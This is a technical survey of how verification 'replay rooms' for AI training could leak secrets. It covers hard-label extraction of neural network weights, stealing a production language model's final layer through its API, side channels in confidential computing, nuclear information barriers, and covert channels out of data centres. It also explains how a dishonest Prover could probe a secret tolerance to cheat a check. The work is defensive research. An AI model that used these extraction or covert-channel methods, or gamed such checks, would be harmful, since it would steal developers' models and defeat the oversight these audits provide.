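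In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues applied this idea to a network with 935,370 parameters and 832 hidden neurons. They recovered most weights to 18 bits of precision or better. But this was a proof of concept with several shortcuts. They read some quantities directly from the network instead of estimating them from labels, assumed they had recovered the earlier layers perfectly, and did not count the time needed to work out which bends belonged to the same neuron.

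Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, estimated that that last step would have taken about 94 years for the first layer alone. Their method handled that layer in 6.4 hours, although they too used direct access to the network to find the bends. In a test that used only labels, they recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, an early network for reading handwritten digits, in 12.65 hours with about 2.1 billion queries. On a network with 64 neurons per layer, they recovered the first two layers up to the signs of the weights, but only 26 neurons in the third.

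In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) found a more basic problem with depth. Some neurons in deeper layers almost never switch off, so the bends that would reveal their weights are extremely hard to find, and the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with depth. The researchers partly avoided this problem by inferring such weights from the behaviour of the next layer.

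Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, were the first to completely extract trained networks with several hidden layers using only labels. They attacked four small networks with 16 neurons in each hidden layer. Networks with four hidden layers took about 5.3 billion queries, and those with six took about 106 billion. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 test inputs, which were random noise rather than real images.

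The smaller networks have 13,546 parameters each, so the attack used about 390,000 queries per parameter. If each parameter takes 32 bits and each label is one of ten, about 130,000 perfectly informative labels could in theory identify the whole network. The attack needed about 40,000 times as many. At 1,000 verdicts per audit, an attacker would need 5.3 million audits to collect 5.3 billion answers, and would recover a network about 74 million times smaller than the model in the running example.

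Attackers in these studies usually know the architecture beforehand, but having to work it out may not be much of an obstacle. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, recovered the exact architecture of every convolutional network they tested, even from labels alone, with few additional queries. These methods are harder to apply to language models, because attention does not produce flat pieces.

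### Recognising training data from labels

A membership inference attack tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Models are often more confident about records they have trained on, so early attacks used the confidence scores that came with each answer. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, showed that the labels alone could be enough. They made many slight changes to an image and recorded how much it had to change before the model labeled it differently. Images from the training data usually had to change more.

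On a model trained on 30,000 images, this method correctly classified 88.0% of images as training data or new to the model, and an attack that used confidence scores classified 88.1% correctly. Both were only about 4.5 percentage points better than guessing that every image the model mislabelled was new to it, which gave 83.5%. In a related experiment, the method needed about 2,500 queries per image to match the attack that used scores. The models were small and had largely memorised their training data. *OSLO* (2024), a later attack paper, adds that such methods usually struggle to identify many training records without also raising many false alarms.

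The same approach fails on large language models, which are typically trained on each text only once or a few times. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of it on a model with 6.9 billion parameters and found them no better than guessing. The paper's own method compares the model's generated words with those of the suspected text. It classified 62% of texts correctly, but with false alarms limited to 1%, it identified only 4.9% of the training texts. In this research, "label-only" means the attacker sees the generated text, which carries far more information than a pass or fail.

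### Accept-or-reject answers in cryptography

Cryptographers met the same problem decades earlier, and their attacks were far more efficient. In 1998, Bleichenbacher studied servers that decrypted a message and reported whether the result had the correct format, in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*. RSA represents a message as a number, and someone who intercepts the encrypted message can multiply that number by any factor without knowing what it is. If the server accepts the altered message, the product must lie in a narrow, known range, which limits what the original number could be.

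For a 1,024-bit key, the attack takes about a million queries. The attacker uses nearly all of them to find the first few altered messages that the server accepts. By Bleichenbacher's formula, the attacker then needs about 11,000 more to find the entire number, or about 11 per bit. The early answers are almost all rejections and reveal very little, but once the attacker can target the queries, each acceptance halves the remaining range, much as in the threshold example.

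In *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (2002), Vaudenay found a similar weakness in another common type of encryption, which adds filler bytes to complete a message's last block. The receiver checks these bytes after decryption. If the receiver reveals whether they are valid, an attacker can decrypt an eight-byte block with 1,024 queries on average, or 16 per bit.

Neither attack requires an explicit verdict. Bleichenbacher described a server that rejects every faulty message in the same way but takes longer when the format is correct, because it then checks a signature. A replay room could also leak information through timing if it reported a mismatched hash at once but a failed tolerance test only after hours of computing. A fixed release time prevents this, as long as the room also gives the same answer for both faults.

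Stopping at the first rejection severely limits such attacks. Vaudenay called a system that stops answering after one wrong guess a "bomb oracle". The encryption protocol TLS ended the session after invalid filler, so an attacker had only one chance in 256 of guessing the last byte of a block, and one in 65,536 of guessing the last two.

An audit of 1,000 segments that stops at the first failure has 1,001 possible outcomes, because the first failure can occur at any of the 1,000 segments or not at all. The outcome carries at most about ten bits, compared with up to 1,000 bits for separate verdicts. But if honest segments fail 1% of the time, the audit will stop after about 100 segments on average, so stopping at the first failure works well only when honest failures are very rare.

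### Which conditions hold in a replay

The two cryptographic attacks and most of the attacks on neural networks require the attacker to choose the inputs. In a replay confined to random segments of committed records, the Verifier cannot choose or alter anything. Vaudenay's remedy was to check that a message is authentic before checking its filler, so that forged messages never reach the sensitive check. The hash check at the start of a replay serves the same purpose.

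A label depends directly on the weights, whereas a verdict shows whether two versions of the same calculation agree. An honest replay should pass whatever the weights are, so even a billion such verdicts might reveal almost nothing about them. The experiments on labels are therefore poor evidence that an ordinary replay is dangerous, but good evidence of what could happen under looser rules.

The most dangerous change would be to let the Verifier supply test programs, because a program inside the room can read the secrets directly. It could search the training data for a customer's name and return a reliable yes or no in one verdict, without the 2,500 queries of a membership attack. A program could also run the model on chosen inputs and release one label at a time, which would recreate the conditions for hard-label extraction, but a thief with direct access to the secrets would have little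 reason to do this.

Banning such programs outright would undermine part of the purpose of verification. Baker and colleagues describe much of the task as identifying which models, data and code a developer used, so that inspectors can run whatever tests they want on them. For example, an agreement might require testing whether a model helps people build weapons of mass destruction.

Allowing repeated replays does much less harm if the threshold stays fixed. If the calculation gives exactly the same result every time, a second verdict adds no information. If the result varies from run to run, the share of runs that pass shows roughly how close the error is to the threshold, and 10,000 repeats would measure that share to within about one percentage point.

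A Verifier that may choose which segments to replay can find changes in the run more quickly. Suppose the Prover switched to new software partway through training but forgot to declare it, so that every later segment fails. The Verifier can find the switch among 1,000 segments in ten replays if it chooses each segment after seeing the previous verdict. Random sampling would take on the order of a thousand replays for similar precision. The date of a software change is rarely a valuable secret, so letting the Verifier choose the segments seems tolerable if it can't also choose the test.

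### What verdicts teach the Prover

Verdicts can also reveal the Verifier's secrets to the Prover. If the tolerance is secret, a dishonest Prover can submit slightly altered segments and see which ones pass. If it fully controlled the size of the alterations, it could locate the tolerance to one part in a million with 20 verdicts, about half of them failures. Each failure risks an investigation, but if honest segments fail 1% of the time, ten more failures over several audits might not stand out.

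A Prover who knows the threshold can cheat right up to it. The attacker in the *OVIG* experiment on altered training did this with a simple limit on the distance between weights. It is probably safer to assume that the Prover knows the threshold and to choose a test that still works.

Research on delegated computation has a more formal version of the problem. *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Gennaro, Gentry and Parno, 2010) describes a method for a weak computer to hand work to a powerful but untrusted one and check the answers with little computation. The weak computer prepares secret values once, which takes a lot of computation, and reuses them for many tasks. The security proof holds only if the untrusted computer never finds out which answers were rejected. If it does, it can submit deliberately faulty answers, use the rejections to learn about the secret values and eventually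 forge an answer that passes. The remedy is to prepare new secret values after a rejection, which means repeating the initial computation.

The Prover will almost certainly learn of a failed replay, because the failure sets off an investigation. Any secret part of the test should therefore be new each time. For instance, if the room compares only a random sample of the weights, it should draw a fresh sample for every replay, after the Prover has committed to its records. Drawing a new sample takes almost no work, unlike the preparation in the scheme by Gennaro and colleagues.

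### Limits on questions and combined verdicts

Choquette-Choo and colleagues doubted that limiting queries would stop their attack, because an attacker can open many accounts with an online service. A replay room has only one Verifier, and the Prover can count every verdict, so a limit is much easier to enforce. The limit would have to cover all audits of the same model.

Running fewer checks weakens detection. Halving the number from 1,000 to 500 hardly matters if the Prover has falsified 1% of the record, because the chance of catching the falsification only falls from 99.996% to 99.3%. If the Prover has falsified only 0.1%, the chance falls from 63% to 39%.

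Fixing the list of test programs in advance limits what the answers can be about. If the parties approve 20 tests and run each once on a finished model, the Verifier gets at most 20 bits, all on agreed subjects. But the Verifier can't follow up a new suspicion without negotiating a new test. The Prover also has to inspect every test program closely, because one that looks harmless could contain a hidden condition that depends on a secret.

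One verdict for a whole batch reveals only one bit, but allowing for honest failures weakens detection. Suppose honest segments fail 1% of the time and the room passes any batch with 20 failures or fewer. Fewer than 0.2% of honest batches then fail. But the room catches a Prover who falsifies 1% of the record only about 43% of the time, compared with 99.996% if a single failure is enough to fail the batch. It catches one who falsifies 2% about 96% of the time.

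Making honest failures rarer avoids most of this loss. If exact matching cut them to one in 100,000, about 99% of honest batches would pass without any allowance. After a failed batch, the Verifier would still need to locate the problem. If only one segment was bad, the Verifier could find it by repeatedly halving the batch, which would take ten more verdicts and bring the total to 11 bits.

### Adding noise to verdicts

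Differential privacy limits how much an output can reveal about any one record. A system satisfies it at level ε if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1, the probabilities differ by at most about 11%, while at ε = 10 they can differ by a factor of up to about 22,000.

The simplest way to apply it to verdicts is to reverse each one at random with a fixed probability. The table assumes that honest segments fail only when their verdicts are reversed. The fourth column gives the number of checks at which falsifying 1% of segments shifts the failure count by three standard deviations, a common threshold for detection.

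| Share of verdicts reversed | ε per verdict | Most information per verdict | Checks needed | Most information in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.92 bits | 930 | 860 bits |
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.53 bits | 12,700 | 6,700 bits |
| 27% | 1.0 | 0.16 bits | 83,000 | 13,000 bits |

Reversing more verdicts at random reduces the leakage from each verdict but raises the limit on total leakage, because the Verifier needs many more checks to detect cheating. Random reversal is therefore a poor way to protect a training recipe.

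Adding noise to the threshold causes fewer false verdicts, because it rarely changes the verdict on a segment whose error is far from the threshold. Suppose the room adds Laplace noise, the usual choice in differential privacy, and that the noise's scale and the honest errors are both a tenth of the threshold. Only about 0.006% of honest segments would then fail.

The strength of this protection depends on how far one training record can move the error magnitude, and nobody appears to have measured this for a replay. If a record could move it by at most a hundredth of the threshold, each verdict would have an ε of 0.1. Adding up the ε values for 1,000 verdicts gives a total of 100. More careful accounting can lower that to a few tens, which is still a weak guarantee. If the noise had to allow for one record moving the error anywhere between zero and twice the threshold, an ε of 1 for a single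 verdict would require so much noise that about a third of honest segments would fail.

The parties would also have to agree on where the noise comes from, since a Prover who controlled it could turn failures into passes and a Verifier who knew it could subtract it. If the Verifier may repeat a segment, the room should reuse the same noise each time, because fresh noise would average out over many repeats.

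Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that training with differential privacy, which limits what the finished model can reveal about its data, was among the few effective defences against their attack. To keep the accuracy of an unprotected model, they had to set ε above 100, where the formal guarantee means very little. Starting from a model trained on public data gave a better balance between privacy and accuracy. A Prover would have to adopt this method before training, and it would protect individual records but not the weights or the recipe.

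## The record of deployed systems built to release only limited results

Engineers have already built machines that process a secret and release only a small, agreed result. The closest precedent for a replay room is the information barrier, a device for inspecting nuclear warheads. About thirty years of work produced several prototypes, but none that both a warhead's owner and an inspector would accept. Researchers found leaks in public language models and in Google's platform for private statistics, both through the agreed outputs and through other channels.

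### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Past nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia counted warheads indirectly, through the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. Under a treaty on the warheads themselves, inspectors would have to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead. A warhead's radiation can show this, but a full measurement would also reveal secrets of its design. An information barrier takes the measurement, analyses it internally and displays only a pass or fail. The warhead's owner, called the host, corresponds to the Prover, and the inspector corresponds to the Verifier.

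Yan and Glaser describe two kinds of test in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. An attribute test checks an agreed property, such as whether an object contains more than two kilograms of plutonium. A template test compares the object's radiation with a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Template tests are closer to replay, which also compares a new result with a secret recorded one.

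Brookhaven National Laboratory began work on one of the first barriers, Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology (CIVET), in the late 1980s. Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues describe the design in *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (2001). A detector measured gamma rays, a single custom-built circuit board analysed them, and the inspector saw only "go" or "no go". The board had no operating system, and its only memory was four removable cards, which held the program, the inspector's check data, the host's template and the temporary results. Before running each word of the program, the board compared it with the inspector's check data and stopped if they disagreed.

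Sandia National Laboratories developed the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) between 1999 and 2001. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes two computers inside a welded steel canister, with a steel plate between them to block radio signals. The "red" computer handled the secret measurements, and the "black" one ran the keypad and display. They communicated by light through pinholes in the plate. Once the red computer had read anything secret, it could send only whole-number codes, each of which made the black computer show a preset message. A battery powered the system, and a filter removed high-frequency noise from the line between the two halves.

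The red computer reduced each measurement to counts in 17 energy bands and compared them with the template roughly as follows:

χ² = (1/17) Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Mᵢ is the new count in a band, Tᵢ is the template's count, and σᵢ² is the variation expected from random noise and normal differences between warheads of the same type. This is a tolerance test, which the object passed if the result was below 4. TRIS kept the size of the error inside the canister.

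The template is a very small secret. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) counts 16 bands and calls it remarkable that so few numbers are enough. If each of the 17 numbers takes 16 bits, the template takes 272 bits, and a leak of one bit per second would reveal it in less than five minutes. The template is closer in size to a list of training settings than to a model's weights.

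CIVET and TRIS both measured real weapons or their components. *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (Zuhoski, Indusi and Vanier, 1999) reports that CIVET verified warheads and components in several exercises for the US government. Yan and Glaser report that TRIS reliably identified several types of weapon and component at Pantex, an American nuclear weapons plant. In August 2000, American specialists at Los Alamos showed Russian officials another barrier, which confirmed six attributes of plutonium. In June 2009, a Russian-designed barrier measured several kilograms of plutonium at Sarov in front of a joint audience.

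These were demonstrations, however, not routine inspections under a treaty. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, concluded that no viable and widely accepted system had emerged. In their view, for a system to succeed, the host would have to allow measurements on secret objects, and the inspector would need high confidence in the result, which might require access to the equipment afterwards.

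### Why no barrier won acceptance

The host needs to be sure that the device can't leak information, and the inspector needs to be sure that it can't give a false pass. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron point out in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (2012) that each side will insist on being the last to examine the device in private, and the last side to do so could also alter it.

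The barrier makes cheating harder to detect. *Challenge Measurements for Authentication* (2009) describes a "hidden switch" that lets the host force a false result. The inspector can't look inside for the switch without seeing the secrets. In an interview with Princeton Engineering (2019), Glaser said that a host who builds the machine and controls its surroundings can make one that "always gives you a green light".

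MacArthur and colleagues propose random selection to solve this problem. The two sides design the device together, and the host approves several identical copies. The inspector picks one at random to use and takes another home to dismantle, so the dismantled copy has never measured a warhead. With ten copies, the host does best by rigging five, which gives about a 28% chance that the inspector uses a rigged copy and takes home a clean one. But this assumes that the inspector would recognise a rigged copy after taking it apart.

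It is hard to be sure that even simple equipment releases only the intended result. Vanier's colleagues included specialists from a Russian institute, who studied how information in CIVET could be protected and how it could be stolen. They warned that memory chips could be disguised as capacitors or resistors, and suggested measuring voltages with the power off to find hidden batteries. They praised the simple hardware and detailed documentation. But CIVET's software relied on commercial compilers and libraries for which they had no description, and they wanted further study of its protection against electromagnetic radiation.

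TRIS also had two gaps. Its commercial signal analyser sat outside the protected canister, as Seager and colleagues acknowledged, and its software check did not cover one logic chip. Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2010), in *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System*, moved the analyser inside the canister and extended the check to that chip. Neither gap is known to have leaked information.

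Kütt and Glaser used much older electronics, basing their information barrier on an Apple IIe computer. Its 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors. Hobbyists and researchers have mapped every transistor, and nobody designing the chip then could have planned a back door for warhead inspections. The prototype could detect subtle differences between radioactive sources in two to three minutes.

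A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, so the machine that repeats the training can't be a very simple device. This history is behind Cankaya's doubts that rival states could both trust a replay cluster. In proposed replay rooms modelled on information barriers, only the device that compares results and releases the verdict can be very simple.

Newer barriers divide the work between the two sides. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon et al., 2024) describes a system with the red and black halves in separate cases and the circuit boards arranged so that inspectors can X-ray them. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack et al., 2024) describes a design in which the host supplies the hardware that handles the secrets and the inspector supplies the program that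 runs on it. In a replay, a Prover could accept such a split only after checking the Verifier's program very closely.

The electronics are not the only reason the agreement is missing. Panda (2026), writing with James McKeon in *Trust, but P(verify)*, argues that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives an example from 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven. Inspections could reassure the other side but also allow spying, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Negotiators setting a leakage budget for replay would similarly have to weigh the assurance gained against the information exposed.

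### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

In *Physical Encryption of Sensitive Gamma-Ray Templates*, Hamel (2019) notes that any system that captures a warhead's spectrum risks leaking it, even behind an information barrier. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a comparison that never records the secret information.

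The method sends neutrons through a warhead towards a set of detectors. With nothing in the way, each detector would count N_max neutrons. The host first measures the smaller count behind a reference warhead, N_ref, and privately preloads the detector with the missing amount. During the inspection, the detector adds the count behind the inspected object, N_item:

total = (N_max − N_ref) + N_item

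If the two objects are identical, every detector ends at N_max, apart from random noise. This noise matches what an empty beam would produce, so the inspector sees nothing they could not have predicted.

The inspector chooses which preloaded detectors to use with which object, to stop the host from pairing a fake warhead with a matching fake preload. With one reference warhead and one fake, the host has a 50% chance of escaping each test. The chance of escaping ten tests with fresh preloads is about one in 1,000.

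The 2014 results were calculations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reported the first experiment, which used arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads. Seven non-electronic detectors recorded neutrons as bubbles. A matching arrangement gave a flat reading, as expected, while four altered ones gave different readings. The hardest to detect had one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 1.3% of the time. The experiment covered only one viewing angle and one neutron energy.

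The secrecy guarantee holds only if the host follows the procedure. If the objects differ, the readings show where, which may reveal part of the secret. Honest errors could have a similar effect. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) lists the alignment of object and detector among the possible sources of information loss. A failed replay of a training run poses the same problem if it returns detailed errors.

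Marleau and colleagues also noted that the method proves only that the objects are alike. All of them could be empty containers unless the inspector has some other reason to trust the reference warhead. Similarly, a successful replay shows that a record is reproducible, but it doesn't rule out other work on the Prover's main cluster.

*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes a later experiment that allows a small leak but limits its usefulness by placing a secret filter in the beam with the object. The paper's analysis finds that inspectors could learn at most the combined mass and isotopes of the object and filter, which would give only upper limits for the object itself. With one to two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium in the filter, those limits would be too loose to reveal anything useful.

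A replay can't use this method to avoid recording the secret, because the computer must read the weights to calculate with them. But exact matching shares the method's main advantage, because the Verifier can predict the result for an honest segment.

### Google's private statistics

Google's Confidential Federated Compute collects encrypted data from people's devices and releases statistics with noise added for differential privacy. The calculations run in confidential virtual machines, which use special hardware to hide their memory from the computer that hosts them. Other software checks that each machine is running approved, open-source code before giving it the decryption keys.

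Four Google researchers looked for ways round this protection. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, listed six side channels:

- the length of messages between machines
- the amount of memory in use
- the timing of messages
- the pattern of reading and writing data
- the pattern of fetching instructions
- the pattern of changes to data in memory

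They showed how a malicious insider could use message length to learn about one person. In their example, the system counts people by the app and type of phone they use. The insider submits data from fake users who all have Android phones, one for each of five apps. If the next person uses Reddit on Android, they fall into an existing group, and the encrypted message to the next machine is 190 bytes long. If they use Reddit on an iPhone, the system has to add a group, and the message grows to 217 bytes. The noise doesn't prevent this, because the system adds it only to the final totals.

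Memory use can reveal the same kind of fact. A table of groups expands in large steps as it fills, so the insider can submit enough fake data to bring it just short of expanding. If the target belongs to a new group, the table then expands. In a test with about 700,000 distinct entries, a standard monitoring tool showed a clear jump in activity when one more entry triggered the expansion. The insider would need access to the host computer but would not have to interfere with the protected machine.

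Bell-Clark and colleagues fixed the first leak by adding a random amount of padding to each message. The padding's relative overhead halved whenever the number of groups doubled. For the memory leak, they designed a table that expands at partly random moments, but they had not implemented it. They left the other four channels to future research. They did not report anyone exploiting any of the six channels.

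In Prover-trusted replay, the Prover has this kind of access to the host computers, but it already knows the secrets. In Verifier-trusted replay, the Verifier could be in the insider's position, but it couldn't add fake data to inputs that the Prover has already committed to.

### Two leaks from public AI services

The agreed output can leak more than its designers expect. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, through the company's public service. That layer multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a matrix of weights to give a score to every token in the vocabulary. There may be 50,000 scores, but they all depend on the same h numbers. An attacker who collects slightly more than h lists of scores can use the mathematical relationships between them to calculate h and then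 the matrix, up to an unknown linear transformation.

OpenAI's service gave users only the highest scores but let them raise the score of any token they chose. By combining these features, the researchers could reconstruct the full lists of scores. For less than $20, they found that the hidden dimension, h, was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They also found h for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its output projection matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder.

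With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, Ada's final layer has roughly 50 million weights. That is thousands of times as many weights as Horvath and colleagues recovered with sensors beside a GPU, although their method recovered actual values. A replay room that releases only verdicts gives an attacker no such list of scores, but the case is still a strong warning against releasing detailed numerical errors just because they look harmless.

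The other leak came from the size and timing of encrypted messages. Many chatbots send their answers a few words at a time. Encryption hides the words, but anyone watching the connection can see how large each piece is and when it arrives. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft trained classifiers to recognise a topic from these patterns. Their test topic was the legality of money laundering, and they compared 100 versions of the question with more than 11,000 unrelated questions.

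The attack worked on most of the 28 language models tested, often scoring above 98% on a standard measure of classification quality. The paper estimates that, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the chosen topic, the classifier for many models would flag at least 5% of the conversations on the topic and no unrelated ones.

OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced defences after McDonald and Bar Or warned them. OpenAI, for example, added text of random length to each piece of an answer. McDonald and Bar Or tested padding, word grouping and extra messages, and each weakened the attack but none stopped it. A replay room has a simpler remedy, because it can send one message of fixed size at a fixed time.

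### How the leaks came to light

| System | Agreed output | Where information could escape | Who identified the problem | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET and TRIS | Pass or fail | No published leak, but possible hidden components and emissions | Designers and Russian reviewers | New designs, but no accepted system |
| Neutron comparison | Detector readings | Through the output, if objects differ or are out of line | Designers and a Sandia panel | Proposals for better calibration and repeated tests |
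| Confidential Federated Compute | Statistics with added noise | Around the output, through message length and memory use | Google researchers | One defence implemented, one proposed |
| OpenAI's language models | Text and token scores | Through the output, in the scores | Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere | Changes to the service |
| Streaming chatbots | Encrypted text | Around the output, through message size and timing | Microsoft researchers | Padding by several providers |

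The only one of these leaks known to have revealed a model's weights came through the agreed output. The leaks through side channels revealed facts about individual users, such as their type of phone or the topic of their question. This pattern partly reflects what the researchers looked for, so it doesn't show that side channels can't reveal weights.

In all these cases, the people who found the problem chose to publish it. A criminal or an intelligence agency would have good reason to keep a working attack secret, and a government might classify a leak it found in its own warhead equipment. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently published a similar attack on language-model scores within days of Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, and others could have found it earlier without telling anyone.

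The absence of reported leaks from CIVET and TRIS is weak evidence that they were secure. Few people could examine the devices, and a hostile inspector had little or no opportunity to attack one while it was measuring a real warhead. Public AI services have had far more users and scrutiny, which may be why researchers have found more leaks in them.

A clean inspection should reassure a Prover more the likelier it was to find a leak if one existed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a replay room has a hidden leak. If inspectors would find such a leak nine times in ten, a clean inspection lowers the chance to about 9%. If they would find it only one time in ten, the chance is still about 47%. Nobody knows the detection rate for a replay room, and it may be close to zero for kinds of leak that no inspector has thought to test for.

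## Engineering studies of physical isolation for replay equipment

MIRI's May 2026 survey of physical leaks covers the known ways to signal out of a data centre and proposes defences against them. It concludes that shielding, jamming and inspections could probably limit hidden signalling to a few kilobits per second, for less than 1% of the cost of the computers. Cankaya, who wrote it, spent three weeks on the research and built no prototype.

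### How fast each route can carry data

Some leakage routes need only software on the sending computer. In *BitJabber*, Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos showed that a program with no special privileges can turn a computer's memory into a radio transmitter. The clock that times the memory chips emits a radio signal, and the program shapes that signal by changing how often it reads the memory. A nearby receiver picked up 300,000 bits per second with an error rate below 1%.

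In *PowerHammer*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) sent data from a computer along power lines by varying its processor's workload. A sensor on the computer's power cable received 1,000 bits per second, but one at the building's main electrical panel received only 10.

Most of the faster routes need a hidden transmitter. In *Indoor airborne ultrasonic wireless communication using OFDM methods*, Jiang and Wright (2017) sent 800 kilobits per second through 0.7 metres of air with special ultrasonic transducers, devices that convert electrical signals into sound and back. By comparison, Zhan and colleagues list an earlier attack that used the noise of ordinary computer fans to send one bit every four seconds.

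The table gives the rates from the survey, except for heat, which comes from the list by Zhan and colleagues.

| Route | Rate | Conditions | Hidden transmitter needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from memory chips | 300 kilobits/s | Close range; 100 kilobits/s through 15 cm of concrete | No |
| Power cable, software only | 1 kilobit/s | Sensor on the computer's own cable | No |
| Magnetic field from the processor | 40 bits/s | 1.5 m away, through a metal cage | No |
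| Heat | 8 bits/hour | Two adjacent computers | No |
| Power cable with a modem | Several megabits/s | Established technology | Yes |
| Sound in air | 800 kilobits/s | 0.7 m; 180 kilobits/s at 6 m | Yes |
| Sound through metal | 17 megabits/s | 63.5 mm of steel | Yes |
| Sound through coolant | 4 megabits/s | Across layers of steel, water and steel | Yes |
| Electrical signal in coolant | Hundreds of kilobits/s | Calculated, not measured | Yes |
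| Vibration picked up by optical fibre | Megabits/s | Expected with optimised hardware | Yes |

The figures for metal and coolant are the least reliable guide to a real server room. The experiments on metal used transducers attached with gel to clean, flat surfaces. A more complicated barrier, made of two steel plates with fluid between them, carried only 19 kilobits per second. In the coolant experiment, the sound crossed the layers, whereas in a data centre it would have to travel along a pipe.

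Every route also needs a receiver. Zhan and colleagues assumed one within a metre or two of the computer, possibly behind a wall. If the replay room were inside the Prover's own building, the Verifier would find it difficult to place a receiver that close unless it already had other equipment nearby. Cankaya's full system includes such equipment in the form of the Verifier's network taps, which record hashes of the data centre's traffic.

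A person carrying a storage device can move data faster than any of these signals. Taking a one-terabyte drive out of the building in ten minutes moves data at an average of 13 gigabits per second. The Verifier's replay machine also stores data, so the Prover could hardly let it leave intact after it has held the weights.

### Enclosures, breaks and filters

Sheet metal stops radio waves very well. At the frequency used in *BitJabber*, a radio wave loses most of its strength within about seven micrometres of steel, so a sheet one millimetre thick is more than enough. The weak points are the doors and the openings for air, water and cables. The survey's design encloses eight racks in sheet metal and fits every opening with a duct that has at least two right-angle bends.

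Some enclosures built to a US National Security Agency standard weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. This would be difficult to match for AI racks, which need a lot of air, power and cabling, so the survey relies on cheaper enclosures combined with jamming.

Metal does not block vibration. *Experimental Validation of Crosstalk Minimization in Metallic Barriers*, by Sugino, Oxandale and colleagues, describes ultrasonic transducers that send power and data through a completely closed metal box. The survey's remedy is to leave air between the racks and put vibration mounts under them. The racks also must not touch the enclosure, because that contact could carry an electrical signal.

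Cooling water can carry signals as both sound and electricity. The survey suggests letting the water fall through open air into a transparent plastic tank, which interrupts the sound and would also expose a cable hidden in the pipe. Electrically connecting the water to the enclosure would drain away any electrical signal. For optical fibres, a device at the boundary can convert the light to an electrical signal and back, which removes any information hidden in the properties of the light.

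Power cables are harder to isolate because they must carry current. A filter can block high frequencies, but it must pass the mains frequency of 50 or 60 hertz, and frequencies well above it, to avoid wasting power. Commercial filters for protecting secret equipment typically let through signals in the kilohertz range. By the survey's calculation, one cable with 10 kilohertz of bandwidth could carry 10,000 bits per second if the signal were as strong as the noise, and about 67,000 if it were 100 times stronger. The eight racks have 64 power cables, which together could carry between 640 kilobits and 4.3 megabits per second.

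Guri and colleagues used frequencies below 24 kilohertz, some of which would pass through such a filter. American limits on electrical noise in power lines start at 150 kilohertz or higher, so a computer can comply with them and still leak data this way.

Slowly changing magnetic fields also pass through metal, and the survey's defences do not cover them. At 40 bits per second, the magnetic signal in the table would leak the ten-kilobyte training recipe in 33 minutes. Such signals fade quickly with distance, so the simplest protection is probably an empty zone of several metres around the racks. Heat signals are much slower, but at eight bits an hour they could still leak the thirty training settings in about half a day.

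### Jamming and the 62-decibel example

If some of the signal still gets out, the defender can drown it in noise. The survey works out how much noise this would take for a radio band one gigahertz wide and a limit of one kilobit per second. Shannon's capacity formula gives:

log₂(1 + SNR) = 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 10⁻⁶

SNR = 2^(10⁻⁶) − 1 ≈ 6.9 × 10⁻⁷

The noise must therefore be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal, which puts the signal about 62 decibels below it.

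Jamming would normally also keep the defender's own sensors from detecting signals. One solution is to pause the jammer and listen, too briefly for the spy to react. The other is to keep the jammer running and give the sensor an exact copy of the noise to subtract. The survey cites a test on ordinary radios in which subtraction removed 39 decibels of jamming, a factor of about 8,000. A spy without the copy can't remove the noise, so any signal strong enough for the spy to read easily would also be easy for the sensor to detect.

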